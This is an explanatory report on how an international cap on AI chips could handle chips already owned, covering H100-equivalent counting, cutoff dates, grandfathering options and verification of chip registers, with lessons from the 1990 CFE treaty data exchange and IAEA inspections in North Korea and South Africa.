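# AI chips already owned when a treaty limit is agreed: baselines, cutoff dates and grandfathering

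## Why chips already owned are a problem for a limit

AI chips are processors specialised for training or running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and they are expensive, so proposals to slow or cap AI development often rely on controlling them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty of this kind, under which the parties would locate existing chips and monitor their use.

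A treaty that caps how many AI chips a country or company may hold has to deal with those already in data centres. Chips that a party held on or before a cutoff date named in the treaty are called legacy chips. Their owners paid a great deal for them, mostly within the last two years. The treaty can exempt these chips, count them partly toward the cap, or require owners to take some out of service. Treating existing assets or holders better than new ones because they were there first is usually called grandfathering. The word comes from voting laws that Southern US states passed between 1890 and 1908, some of which exempted a man from the literacy test if his ancestors could vote before the Civil War.

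### What a limit would count

The number of chips a country owns is a poor measure of its computing capacity, because a recent chip can do several times the work of an older one. The H100-equivalent (H100e) accounts for this by expressing every chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A seventh-generation TPU is worth about 2.3 H100e. Dividing capacity by units in the database's quarterly sales table gives about 0.32 for Nvidia's older A100, about 2.5 for its newer B200, and 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia sold to China. A cap of one million chips could therefore allow 150,000 H100e if a country had bought only H20s, or about 2.5 million if it had bought only B200s.

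The unit is based on chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. The sales estimates are also imprecise, and most of their 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A treaty could settle how to compare chips by setting a conversion rate for each model, but narrowing the sales estimates requires finding out how many chips there are.

A treaty can limit the chips that firms produce, the chips that buyers purchase, or the stock that a party holds at any moment. Only a stock limit forces a decision about old chips. A cap on production or purchases lets everybody keep what they already have, so it grandfathers all existing chips without needing a clause to do so. Such caps also act slowly. According to Epoch's figures, the industry sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025, so holding production at that level would still add about 13 million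 a year, minus whatever wears out. Even if production stopped completely, existing chips would keep running until they failed or their owners retired them.

"Holding" also needs a definition, since some of the heaviest users of AI computing own very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025, and OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American technology companies hold over 70% of the world total, so a cap on owners would fall mainly on them, whereas a cap on users would fall partly on companies that rent chips from them, such as OpenAI.

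### The size and age of the stock

The industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some of that was not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave reported a lag of about three months between delivery and paid use in May 2025, and of a few weeks by late that year. If the typical lag is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, and the full 20 million by the end of March 2026. If it is two quarters, only 12 million were operating at the end of 2025. On these assumptions, between a fifth and two fifths of the total sold was not yet in service. Some of it may not have reached its final buyer, since Nvidia can book revenue when it sells to a server maker.

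The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and additions to it are growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the most recent figure, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. Additions grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, but the quantities are now much larger. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

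How long a chip stays in service is less certain. Epoch AI says an Nvidia chip typically lasts probably three to six years, but says elsewhere that the exact figure is disputed. Its sales totals do not subtract retired chips, which makes little difference while the stock grows this fast.

Because the stock of AI chips has grown fast, nearly all of it is young. Epoch's quarterly median estimates add up to 16.5 million H100e sold between the start of 2022 and the end of September 2025. About 15.5 million of that, or 94%, was sold since the start of October 2023 and so was less than two years old at the end of the period. The true share is probably a little lower, because the table has no figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024 and none for any company before 2022. If a stock grows by a factor *g* each year and nothing retires, the share younger than two years is 1 − 1/*g*². This formula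 gives similar results: 89% for a stock that triples annually and 84% for one that grows 2.5-fold.

If the 2.5-fold trend holds, the 13 million H100e added in 2025 would be followed by about 33 million in 2026. The total at the end of 2026 would then be about 53 million, with 87% of it under two years old and more than 60% under one. This extrapolation is rough, and Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, though they are not statistically significant. But the size of the legacy stock clearly depends a great deal on the cutoff date. On these numbers, moving the cutoff from the end of 2026 to the end of 2025 would reclassify 33 million H100e from old stock to new.

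### What each treatment gives to whom

Three invented countries make the options easier to compare. Country A holds 10 million H100e and has 4 million on order. Country B holds 1 million and has 1 million on order. Country C holds 50,000 and has none on order. For scale, the largest single AI site in late March 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, had about 690,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 14 times Country C's stock. Where the treaty sets a common cap, the invented figure is 6 million H100e per country.

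Under full exemption, legacy chips don't count toward the cap, so a country keeps all of them and may add up to 6 million new chips. Under discounted counting, legacy chips count at less than their full capacity, here at half. Under full counting from the first day, legacy chips count like any others, and a country above the cap has to take chips out of service.

A freeze sets each country's limit at whatever it held when the parties agreed the treaty, rather than setting a common cap. A phase-down starts from that baseline and lowers the limit on a schedule, here by a tenth of the baseline each year for five years.

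The table shows the most each country could hold, in millions of H100e. The figure in brackets applies if chips on order count as old stock.

| Treatment | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 10 (14) | 1 (2) | 0.05 |
| Full exemption | 16 (20) | 7 (8) | 6.05 |
| Discounted counting, at half | 11 (12) | 6.5 (7) | 6.025 |
| Full counting from the first day | 6 (6) | 6 (6) | 6 |
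| Freeze | 10 (14) | 1 (2) | 0.05 |
| Phase-down, after five years | 5 (7) | 0.5 (1) | 0.025 |

Exemption, discounting and full counting differ only in *d*, the fraction at which an old chip counts toward the common cap. Full exemption is *d* = 0, full counting is *d* = 1, and discounting is anything in between. If a country's old stock is *S* and the cap is *L*, the country may hold *L* + (1 − *d*)*S* chips in total, provided that *dS* fits under the cap. If it does not, the ceiling is *L*/*d* and the country has to shed some old chips. Country A would have to start shedding chips once *d* rose above 0.6.

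Under full exemption, A can install all 4 million of the chips it has ordered and buy 2 million more. If old chips count at half, A's 10 million use up 5 million of the cap, which leaves room for 1 million new ones. To install the other 3 million, A would have to retire 6 million H100e of old chips, because retiring a chip makes room for only half its capacity. A would then have 8 million in total, compared with 11 million if it installed only the 1 million that fit. Under a freeze that ignores orders, A and B would each have to retire as much old capacity as they install.

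Whether a treatment protects A's lead depends on whether the lead is measured as a gap or a ratio. Full exemption keeps the gap between A and B at 9 million H100e, but the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1 if both build up to their ceilings. A freeze keeps both the gap and the ratio. A phase-down halves the gap but keeps the ratio, so A still has 200 times as much as C at the end. Country C has almost no old chips to protect. It would care mainly about whether there is a common cap, because full counting would let it hold 120 times as much as a freeze would.

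The three countries together hold 11.05 million H100e before the treaty, and a freeze keeps the total there. With a cap of 6 million per country, full counting would let the total rise to 18 million, because B and C have room to grow, and full exemption would let it rise to about 29 million. With a cap of 1 million per country, full counting would reduce the total to 3 million at most, while full exemption would still allow about 14 million. A party that wants less computing in the world could therefore rank the same five options differently from a party that wants a fairer division of it.

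### Rights that end with the chip and rights that outlast it

The table gives ceilings for particular moments. How they change afterwards depends on whether the favourable treatment is tied to the chip or to its holder. If it is tied to the chip, it ends when the chip is retired. Country A's ceiling would start at 16 million H100e and fall to 6 million, the same as everyone else's, as its 10 million H100e of old chips wore out. If it is tied to the holder, A could replace each retired chip with a new one and claim the same treatment for it, so its ceiling would stay at 16 million H100e for as long as the treaty lasts.

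That difference takes a while to appear, because most of the stock is new at the cutoff date. Suppose that every chip lasts exactly four years, and that A's stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year up to the cutoff. About 86% of its old capacity would still be in service after two years and about 62% after three, and the rest would go out of service during the fourth year. A country that cannot easily buy new chips also has good reason to keep its old ones running longer, so a life of three to six years, estimated in a market without a cap, may be too short under a cap.

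Discounted counting raises the same issue. If a replacement inherits the half weight of the chip it replaces, A can hold 11 million H100e indefinitely. If replacements count in full, A's holdings gradually fall to 6 million. A freeze normally allows replacement, since it limits the total quantity and not which chips make it up. Without a right to replace chips, a freeze becomes a phase-down as the hardware fails.

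The unit used to count replacements also matters. If the treaty let A swap chips one for one, replacing H100s with B200s would multiply that part of its capacity by about 2.5, and replacing A100s with B200s would multiply it by eight. Measuring replacements in H100e would prevent these increases, at least going by the chips' specifications on paper.

### Diplomacy as of December 2026

No international agreement caps AI chips. In September 2026, after weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to keep talking about AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents.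 The Chinese State Council described the same two things but called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither passage mentions chips or any limit. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the AI item was part of an eight-point consensus from the summit, which also produced a $30 billion tariff-reduction arrangement and a trade council.

The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November, and the experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little from the talks beyond a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group pointed out that even for this, each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official,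 thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. A chip cap would require much more, starting with each side declaring the chips it owns. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist.

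## The 1990 baseline exchange on conventional forces in Europe

Governments have declared their stocks of tanks and aircraft to each other before. In the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the 16 members of NATO and the 6 members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact agreed to equal limits on their weapons in Europe. They declared their holdings to each other on 18 November 1990 and signed the treaty the next day. The Soviet figures set off a dispute that lasted until June 1991 and delayed ratification in every signatory country. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023, and nearly all the other parties had suspended it by the end of 2025.

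### Ceilings and the duty to cut

The treaty limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, so weapons in Siberia or North America did not count. Each bloc could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 aircraft and 2,000 helicopters, or 78,800 items in all. No single country could hold more than roughly a third of the two blocs' combined total, a limit that affected only the Soviet Union. After the Warsaw Pact members divided their share, the Soviet limit was 52,975 items.

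The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), a report recommending ratification, explains how the holdings a state declared determined how much it had to cut. Each state had to get rid of any holdings in the zone above its national limit, counted either at signature or when the treaty entered into force, whichever was greater. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks against a limit of 13,150, so it had to remove 7,544.

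This formula made the signature date very important. Each tank the Soviet Union moved out of the zone before signature reduced the number it had to destroy by one, but moving a tank out afterwards made no difference because it would already have been declared. Understating the baseline reduced the number of tanks a country had to destroy, but didn't raise the number it could legally keep, which the treaty fixed separately. Under a freeze, by contrast, a country would gain by overstating its baseline.

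### What each state listed

The negotiators agreed on most of the treaty without seeing the figures it would be based on. The Warsaw Pact had published detailed data on its forces for the first time in January 1989, which the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* described as a mostly political move. In March 1990 a British minister told Parliament that the two sides would formally exchange data matching the agreed definitions only when they signed (Hansard, 1990).

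The exchange took place in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. According to a history of the treaty on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, delegates put stacks of data books on long rows of tables, then went from table to table to collect everyone else's. Each country's data came in six charts, according to the same history. The first gave the command structure, with a label for every unit and the two levels of command above it. The second gave national totals by type of weapon and, for ground weapons, by region. The third broke the holdings down by unit and included places where weapons were often present, such as repair shops and training grounds.

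The fourth chart covered treaty-limited weapons that were in the zone but not in service with the regular armed forces. These included weapons waiting for export or disposal and weapons held by internal security forces. The fifth listed what inspectors could visit, and the sixth listed the airports and harbours where they could enter the country.

Two terms in the fifth chart later became important for inspections. An "object of verification" was a unit of about regiment size that held weapons limited by the treaty, or a storage depot, repair unit or airfield where such weapons were usually present. A "declared site" was the bounded area where one or more of these objects were located. Warner Barracks in Bamberg, Germany, was one declared site with three American objects of verification. The number of objects determined how many inspections a country had to accept, and the declared sites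 determined where inspectors could go.

States then had 90 days to correct their figures. They also had to submit new data 30 days after the treaty entered into force, at the end of the 40-month reduction period, and every December.

### How inspectors tested the figures

During the baseline validation period, the first 120 days after the treaty entered into force, each country had to accept inspections equal in number to 20% of its objects of verification. The Soviet Union had declared about 900 objects, so it had to accept about 180 inspections. It could not refuse an inspection at a declared site. According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the Senate report, the other signatories could also ask to inspect undeclared sites, but the host could refuse these "challenge" inspections if it gave reasonable assurance that the sites held no weapons limited by the treaty.

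Teams of at most nine inspectors compared what they found with the declaration. Before leaving the site, they wrote a report, which the host's escorts countersigned. According to the Senate report posted on the Federation of American Scientists site, some experts thought that about 7 inspections would detect a 20% discrepancy at declared sites with 75% confidence, and 11 would detect it with 90% confidence. These numbers are close to 1 − 0.8ⁿ, the chance that at least one of *n* random inspections hits a site with a discrepancy when one site in five has one. Smaller violations are much harder to catch this way. If only one Soviet object in fifty had a discrepancy, inspectors would have needed about 110 visits for the same 90% confidence.

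Inspections also did not begin until the treaty came into operation in July 1992, 20 months after the exchange and after the Soviet Union had broken up. Inspectors could count the tanks at a base in 1992, but not how many had been there in November 1990. For the original Soviet figures, Western governments had to rely on satellites, other intelligence and what Soviet officials told them.

### Weapons moved beyond the Urals

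In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 141,780 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured combat vehicles in the zone, according to figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists history. In November 1990 it declared 63,870, about 78,000 fewer. Soviet officials said they had destroyed or exported 10,900 weapons and converted 8,900 armoured carriers into a version that the treaty did not limit. That would leave about 58,000 unaccounted for, which is consistent with the same history's account that the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 items to bases and depots east of the Urals.

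These moves were legal, because nobody had signed the treaty yet, and they weren't secret. The chief of the Soviet General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had described many of them at a Pentagon press conference in early October, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had sent his American counterpart, James Baker, a detailed letter on 13 October. The Senate committee thought the Soviet Union made the moves partly because it had promised unilateral cuts and agreed to pull its troops out of Eastern Europe, and partly because its military wanted to avoid having to destroy the weapons.

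Whatever the motive, moving the weapons reduced both the number the Soviet Union had to destroy and the number of inspections it had to accept. American officials had once expected it to destroy about 100,000 items, but in November 1991 the committee's estimate was about 23,000. The number of Soviet objects of verification fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, because units that had given up their weapons no longer counted. The Soviet negotiator had told colleagues only weeks earlier to expect 1,600. Since the inspection quota was a fifth of the objects, a drop from 1,500 to 900 cut the number of baseline inspections from 300 to 180.

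The West had two chances to prevent this. When the talks began, NATO considered proposing a freeze on weapon levels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed*. It dropped the idea partly because a freeze would have kept Soviet forces in Eastern Europe just as pressure was building there for them to leave. Some NATO members also wanted to sell or give their older weapons to allies outside Europe. The United States sent 700 tanks from its European stocks to Egypt. This seems to conflict with the claim in the Federation of American Scientists history that no other nation had transferred any weapons outside its borders.

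Shortly before signature, the United States proposed moving the baseline back to September, which would have made several thousand more Soviet weapons eligible for destruction. The treaty kept the signature date as the baseline. The Soviet tank count in the zone had fallen by another 4,200 between 1 August and 18 November.

British ministers asked Moscow for assurances about the weapons beyond the Urals and had received only partial information by December, according to Hansard. In June 1991 the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles east of the Urals by the end of 1995, 14,500 items in all. A senator quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a transcript of the July 1991 hearings, said this was a quarter of what had gone east. The Soviet Union also promised not to build a strategic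 reserve from the remaining weapons or store them in sets ready for military units.

The pledge was political, not legally binding, and gave other countries no right to inspect. Russia, which inherited the pledge, had to leave evidence of destruction that satellites could see. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general announced that Russia would miss it, citing the cost. In May 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000.

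### The 20,000 to 40,000 missing items

American officials also suspected that the Soviet Union had left weapons off its list. They told President George Bush that the declaration listed 20,000 to 40,000 fewer items than they had expected, including 6,000 to 11,000 fewer tanks and 3,000 fewer combat aircraft.

Most of this gap came from errors in the American estimates. Richard Kerr of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1991 that his analysts had roughly agreed with the Soviet figures in mid-1988 and had followed the withdrawals through 1989. In 1990 the withdrawals sped up, and the analysts could no longer identify all the units that were giving up weapons. Shevardnadze's letter had already described the withdrawals in detail, and its figures supported the Soviet declaration. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 to 3,000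 items, about 3 to 4% of the 71,645 that the Soviet Union had declared.

Part of the remaining discrepancy was a matter of timing. Between 800 and 1,000 items reached depots beyond the Urals about a month after signature, and analysts could not prove where they had been on the day of signature. "We only know, sir, where it ended up," Kerr told the senators. Analysts also saw about 800 undeclared items being destroyed in the zone after signature. They thought the Soviet Union had included these in the 10,900 it claimed to have disposed of already. Kerr's best judgement was that the declaration described what the Soviet military intended to have in the zone by the time the treaty entered into force, which would make it a false count but not an attempt to hide forces.

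Additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report disputed this. They accused the Soviet Union of fraud and claimed that it had left out about 18,000 items, with hard evidence for 4,000 of them. By that count, the Soviet Union should have had to cut 37,670 items, not the 19,670 that followed from its declaration. The testimony they quoted, from the American negotiator James Woolsey, supports the figure of 4,000 much better than the figure of 18,000. He listed about 800 aircraft, about as many ground weapons, and further items in "the very low thousands".

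The committee kept the Soviet baseline instead of substituting an American one. As a condition of ratification, it required the United States to keep seeking clarification, and to seek extra cuts if the president found that a country had held more than it declared.

### Tanks in the navy

The hardest dispute was over whether to count weapons that everybody agreed existed. The Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions to its naval infantry and given other equipment to a new coastal defence force. It argued that these weapons did not count because the treaty did not cover naval forces. It also left out the Strategic Rocket Forces' armoured vehicles, which it said were for internal security.

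The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments* reproduces the official American commentary on this dispute. The Soviet declaration had left out over 6,000 such items. In February 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count some of them, which left almost 5,500 uncounted. The naval infantry and coastal defence forces held 3,738 of these, and the rocket forces held 1,701.

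The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected the Soviet argument. Under Article III, every weapon of a limited type in the zone counted unless it fell under a listed exception, and none covered tanks that belonged to a navy. Woolsey told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" On 14 February 1991 Baker announced that Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate.

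Officials in Washington disagreed about the Soviet motive. Some at the Pentagon called it "plain old chiseling", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger* (1991). A State Department expert thought the Soviet General Staff wanted future talks to cover navies and was trying to keep as many weapons in Europe as it could now that its allies no longer provided a buffer.

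Moiseyev brought a compromise to Washington in May, and all 22 signatories adopted a version of it on 14 June. The naval infantry and coastal defence units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to cut an equal number elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. At least half of these cuts had to take place inside the zone. The rocket forces could keep their 1,701 vehicles outside the count but could not add to them. None of these units became objects of verification, so inspectors could visit them only through challenge inspections.

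The 3,738 extra cuts and the 19,670 from the declaration total 23,408, which seems to be the source of the Senate committee's figure of about 23,000. Neither side had to give up its reading of Article III. In a legally binding statement outside the treaty, the Soviet Union accepted that weapons of a type limited by the treaty would count from then on regardless of which service held them, unless the treaty or the statement specified otherwise. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

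### Three faults, and what they would look like for chips

The dispute involved a false count, an accurate count taken after equipment had been moved, and an accurate count that used disputed categories. Better inspection helps mainly with false counts. The other two problems depend on what the treaty covers and when counting starts.

A country could give a false count of its chips by leaving a data centre off the list or by reporting chips as scrapped while they are still running. Honest errors and lies would be hard to tell apart at first, as they were in 1990. Outside estimates of chip sales are so imprecise that a gap between one of them and a country's declaration would be weak evidence of cheating. Timing would also cause trouble, because many chips are in transit to data centres at any given moment. An inspector who finds a rack of chips two months after the baseline date cannot tell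 by looking whether they were in the country on that date. Chip registers, covered in the next section, are one way to find out.

Relocation would be a worse problem for chips than it was for tanks. Under full counting, Country A would have to retire 4 million of its 10 million H100e to meet the common cap of 6 million. If it first moves 3 million to data centres in a country outside the treaty, it can truthfully declare 7 million and retire only 1 million.

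The West could tolerate Soviet tanks in Siberia because they were far from Europe and many were rusting outdoors. NATO's commander thought it would take months to mobilise forces with them. But a chip hosted abroad can work for its owner over a network as soon as it is plugged in. A chip treaty based only on location would therefore miss computing power that a party still controls. Counting chips by owner would cover those that a company moves abroad but still owns, though not those that it sells to a foreign firm and rents back. To cover these, the treaty would also have to count chips by who uses them.

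AI chips could raise the same kind of dispute as the naval infantry did, over which categories the treaty covers. A government could transfer chips to its military or intelligence agencies and claim that the treaty covers only commercial AI. A company could describe its chips as hardware for graphics or scientific simulation, even if they can also train AI models. The 1991 settlement suggests a rule that counts every chip above a stated performance level, whoever holds it and whatever they call it, unless it falls under a listed exception.

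The listed exceptions would need limits too. CFE exempted weapons awaiting export, and between its original declaration and the corrected one, Czechoslovakia greatly increased the number it planned to sell abroad, to about 5,560 items, almost half of everything it had declared in November. The treaty allowed this exemption only for exports consistent with a country's normal practices, and the United States and others challenged the size of the Czechoslovak plans on that ground. A chip treaty that exempted unsold inventory would need a similar test, or a company could avoid having its chips counted by leaving them with a dealer until the inspection ended.

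## Declaring an AI chip stock and checking the declaration

The most detailed proposal for a chip register is Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Article V requires each country to find its chips, list them and keep them where inspectors can watch them. It doesn't limit how many chips a country may hold, but a stock limit would need much the same information for its baseline.

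### What countries would have to list

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, work together, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify.

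Within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, each country must move its covered clusters into declared facilities and give a register of them to the treaty's technical body. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects that link them. The country must update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for the technical body to approve the move.

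The draft does not exempt existing chips from monitoring. An A100 bought in 2021 must be registered on the same terms as a chip bought last week, although the draft makes some allowance for existing AI models. The only exemption is for sets of 16 H100e or fewer, which can stay outside the declared facilities provided their owners don't network them into something larger, rotate them between sites or use them for banned training. Article V also forbids splitting a large cluster to get under the threshold.

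A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed, and its owner needs permission to salvage parts from it. This rule deals with one kind of false count, in which a company reports chips as scrapped but keeps running them.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100e partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to complete a training run large enough for the treaty to ban. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100e, are unsure about those of 1,000, and expect the services to have difficulty finding those below 100.

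The deadline of 120 days looks too short for the smallest clusters. Under an appendix to the same draft, authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100e from the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find all those between 16 and 100. Most chips are in large clusters, so the register could still cover most of the stock early. Large data centres would stay in place under their existing owners. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely.

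A stock limit would also require every register to describe holdings on the same date, which Article V does not set. If the industry sells 33 million H100e a year, as the 2026 trend suggests, it would sell about 11 million in 120 days. A country that filed on the last of those days could have a much larger stock than it had on the first.

### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

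Correctness is easier to check because the register lists each chip's location. Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and look for the chips, then pick chips from the racks and look for them on the register. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The required sample is about the same whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million.

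Sampling matters because there are so many chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that inspecting every AI chip often and in detail would be infeasible, but they think a reasonable number of inspectors could check each data centre's hardware once and then return at random or to investigate suspicions.

The identifiers also have to be hard to copy. Nvidia's H100 has a secret cryptographic key in its hardware, but Harack and colleagues report serious doubts about how secure such keys are. Adhesive glitter might be enough if inspectors only need to check chips occasionally and in person. They would photograph the glitter's random pattern and compare it on the next visit. Unique identifiers would be especially useful under a freeze, because a country would gain by overstating its baseline and could try to do so by showing inspectors the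 same racks at two sites.

Sampling chips from a register can't reveal chips that were left off it. Finding one undeclared data centre shows that a declaration is incomplete, but showing that there are none means searching everywhere one could be. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Inspectors therefore need evidence of completeness from outside the declaration.

Some governments will also have security reasons for leaving military chips out of their declarations, because a register that gives the location of every such chip would help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could instead accept public responsibility for a chip without revealing where it is, and support its claims about the chip in other ways, including challenge inspections. This would keep military chips in the count, though inspectors would find it harder to confirm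 that they exist.

### North Korea's plutonium and South Africa's uranium

A country that accepts full IAEA safeguards sends the agency an initial report on the nuclear material it holds. In its May 1992 report, North Korea declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors checked the report against samples of waste and wipes of surfaces in the plant where North Korea had separated the plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportions of the two show roughly when someone last purified the material. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium it had presented as its product.

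So the declared history was false, and the inventory was probably incomplete. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that appeared in satellite images to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

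South Africa joined that treaty in July 1991 and sent its initial report in October. It declared its highly enriched uranium but did not say that it had made the uranium for bombs. Inspectors used operating records to calculate how much the enrichment plant could have produced since the 1970s. Their first calculations did not balance. Some of the uranium-235 had gone into waste, and the amount was hard to work out afterwards.

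In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His government then let inspectors visit the former weapons sites, read the programme's records and interview its staff. In September the IAEA reported that the declared quantities were consistent with its production estimates and that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. It had not proved that nothing was missing, even after nearly two years of work with a cooperative government.

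Chip inspectors would have less physical evidence, because a chip leaves no chemical residue in a building it used to occupy. They would depend more on records of what had been produced and where it had gone, the kind of evidence that settled the South African case.

### Records to set against a chip declaration

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. These may be hard to detect, and better distributed training could let many small sites work together as one large one. The supply chain is easier to watch because it has few companies in it.

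Sales records are the obvious place to start. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. But sales records can give the wrong location, because the buyer may have resold the chips or installed them in another country.

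Inspectors could use foundry output to check the sellers. They could estimate a factory's output by multiplying the number of silicon wafers it processed by the number of chips on each wafer and by the yield, the share of chips that work. If they knew the first two figures exactly but knew only that the yield was between 70% and 80%, their estimate would be uncertain by about 7% in either direction. The estimate would cover the factory's whole output, so they would still need sales records to divide the total between countries.

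Electricity use can reveal an undeclared site. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they haven't become data centres. Harack and colleagues also see grid data as a way to find omissions, but warn that governments treat the layout of their power grids as sensitive. Power data can't rule out a hidden stock, because chips stored in a warehouse draw no power.

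Inspectors can then total the chips they count at each site and compare the result with the other records. A country might agree to such a count only at declared sites. Inspectors could then use the count to check that the declaration is correct, but they would need the sales, foundry and power data to check that it is complete.

Smuggling distorts comparisons between declarations and sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but give no source for this range. If the chips passed through another country, that country's declaration would look incomplete, because the sales records would show chips it no longer had. China could leave them off its declaration and still match the official records of sales to China.

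### What a gap of 1.5 million would prove

Suppose Country A, the largest of the three invented countries, declares 10 million H100e. Sales data suggest that 12 million had reached it by the baseline date, and its companies recorded scrapping 0.5 million. That leaves 1.5 million H100e unaccounted for, about twice the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

If the shipment figure came from public estimates whose high end was twice the low end, the true figure could be from about 8.5 million to 17 million. The gap could then be as large as 6.5 million, or A could have declared 2 million more than it had left after scrapping. Errors for different quarters would partly cancel in the total, so this range may be too wide. Even so, it would be hard to base an accusation on such data.

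A treaty that gave inspectors access to sellers' records might narrow the shipment figure to within 0.4 million H100e. Scrappage would remain uncertain, because no inspector watched chips being destroyed before the treaty existed. Some failed chips are thrown away without a record, and some chips that a company lists as scrapped go to a second-hand dealer. The table is in millions of H100e. Its ranges for shipments and scrappage are invented, and its range for smuggling out of A is the one Scher and colleagues give for H100s smuggled into China.

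| | Best figure | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped to A | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Scrapped before the baseline date | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Declared by A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gap before smuggling | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Smuggled out of A | unknown | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gap after smuggling | unknown | −0.3 | 2.0 |

If smuggling is ignored, the gap is at least 0.7 million, so A's declaration must be incomplete. When smuggling is included, the gap could be anywhere from −0.3 million to 2 million, so A may have hidden nothing.

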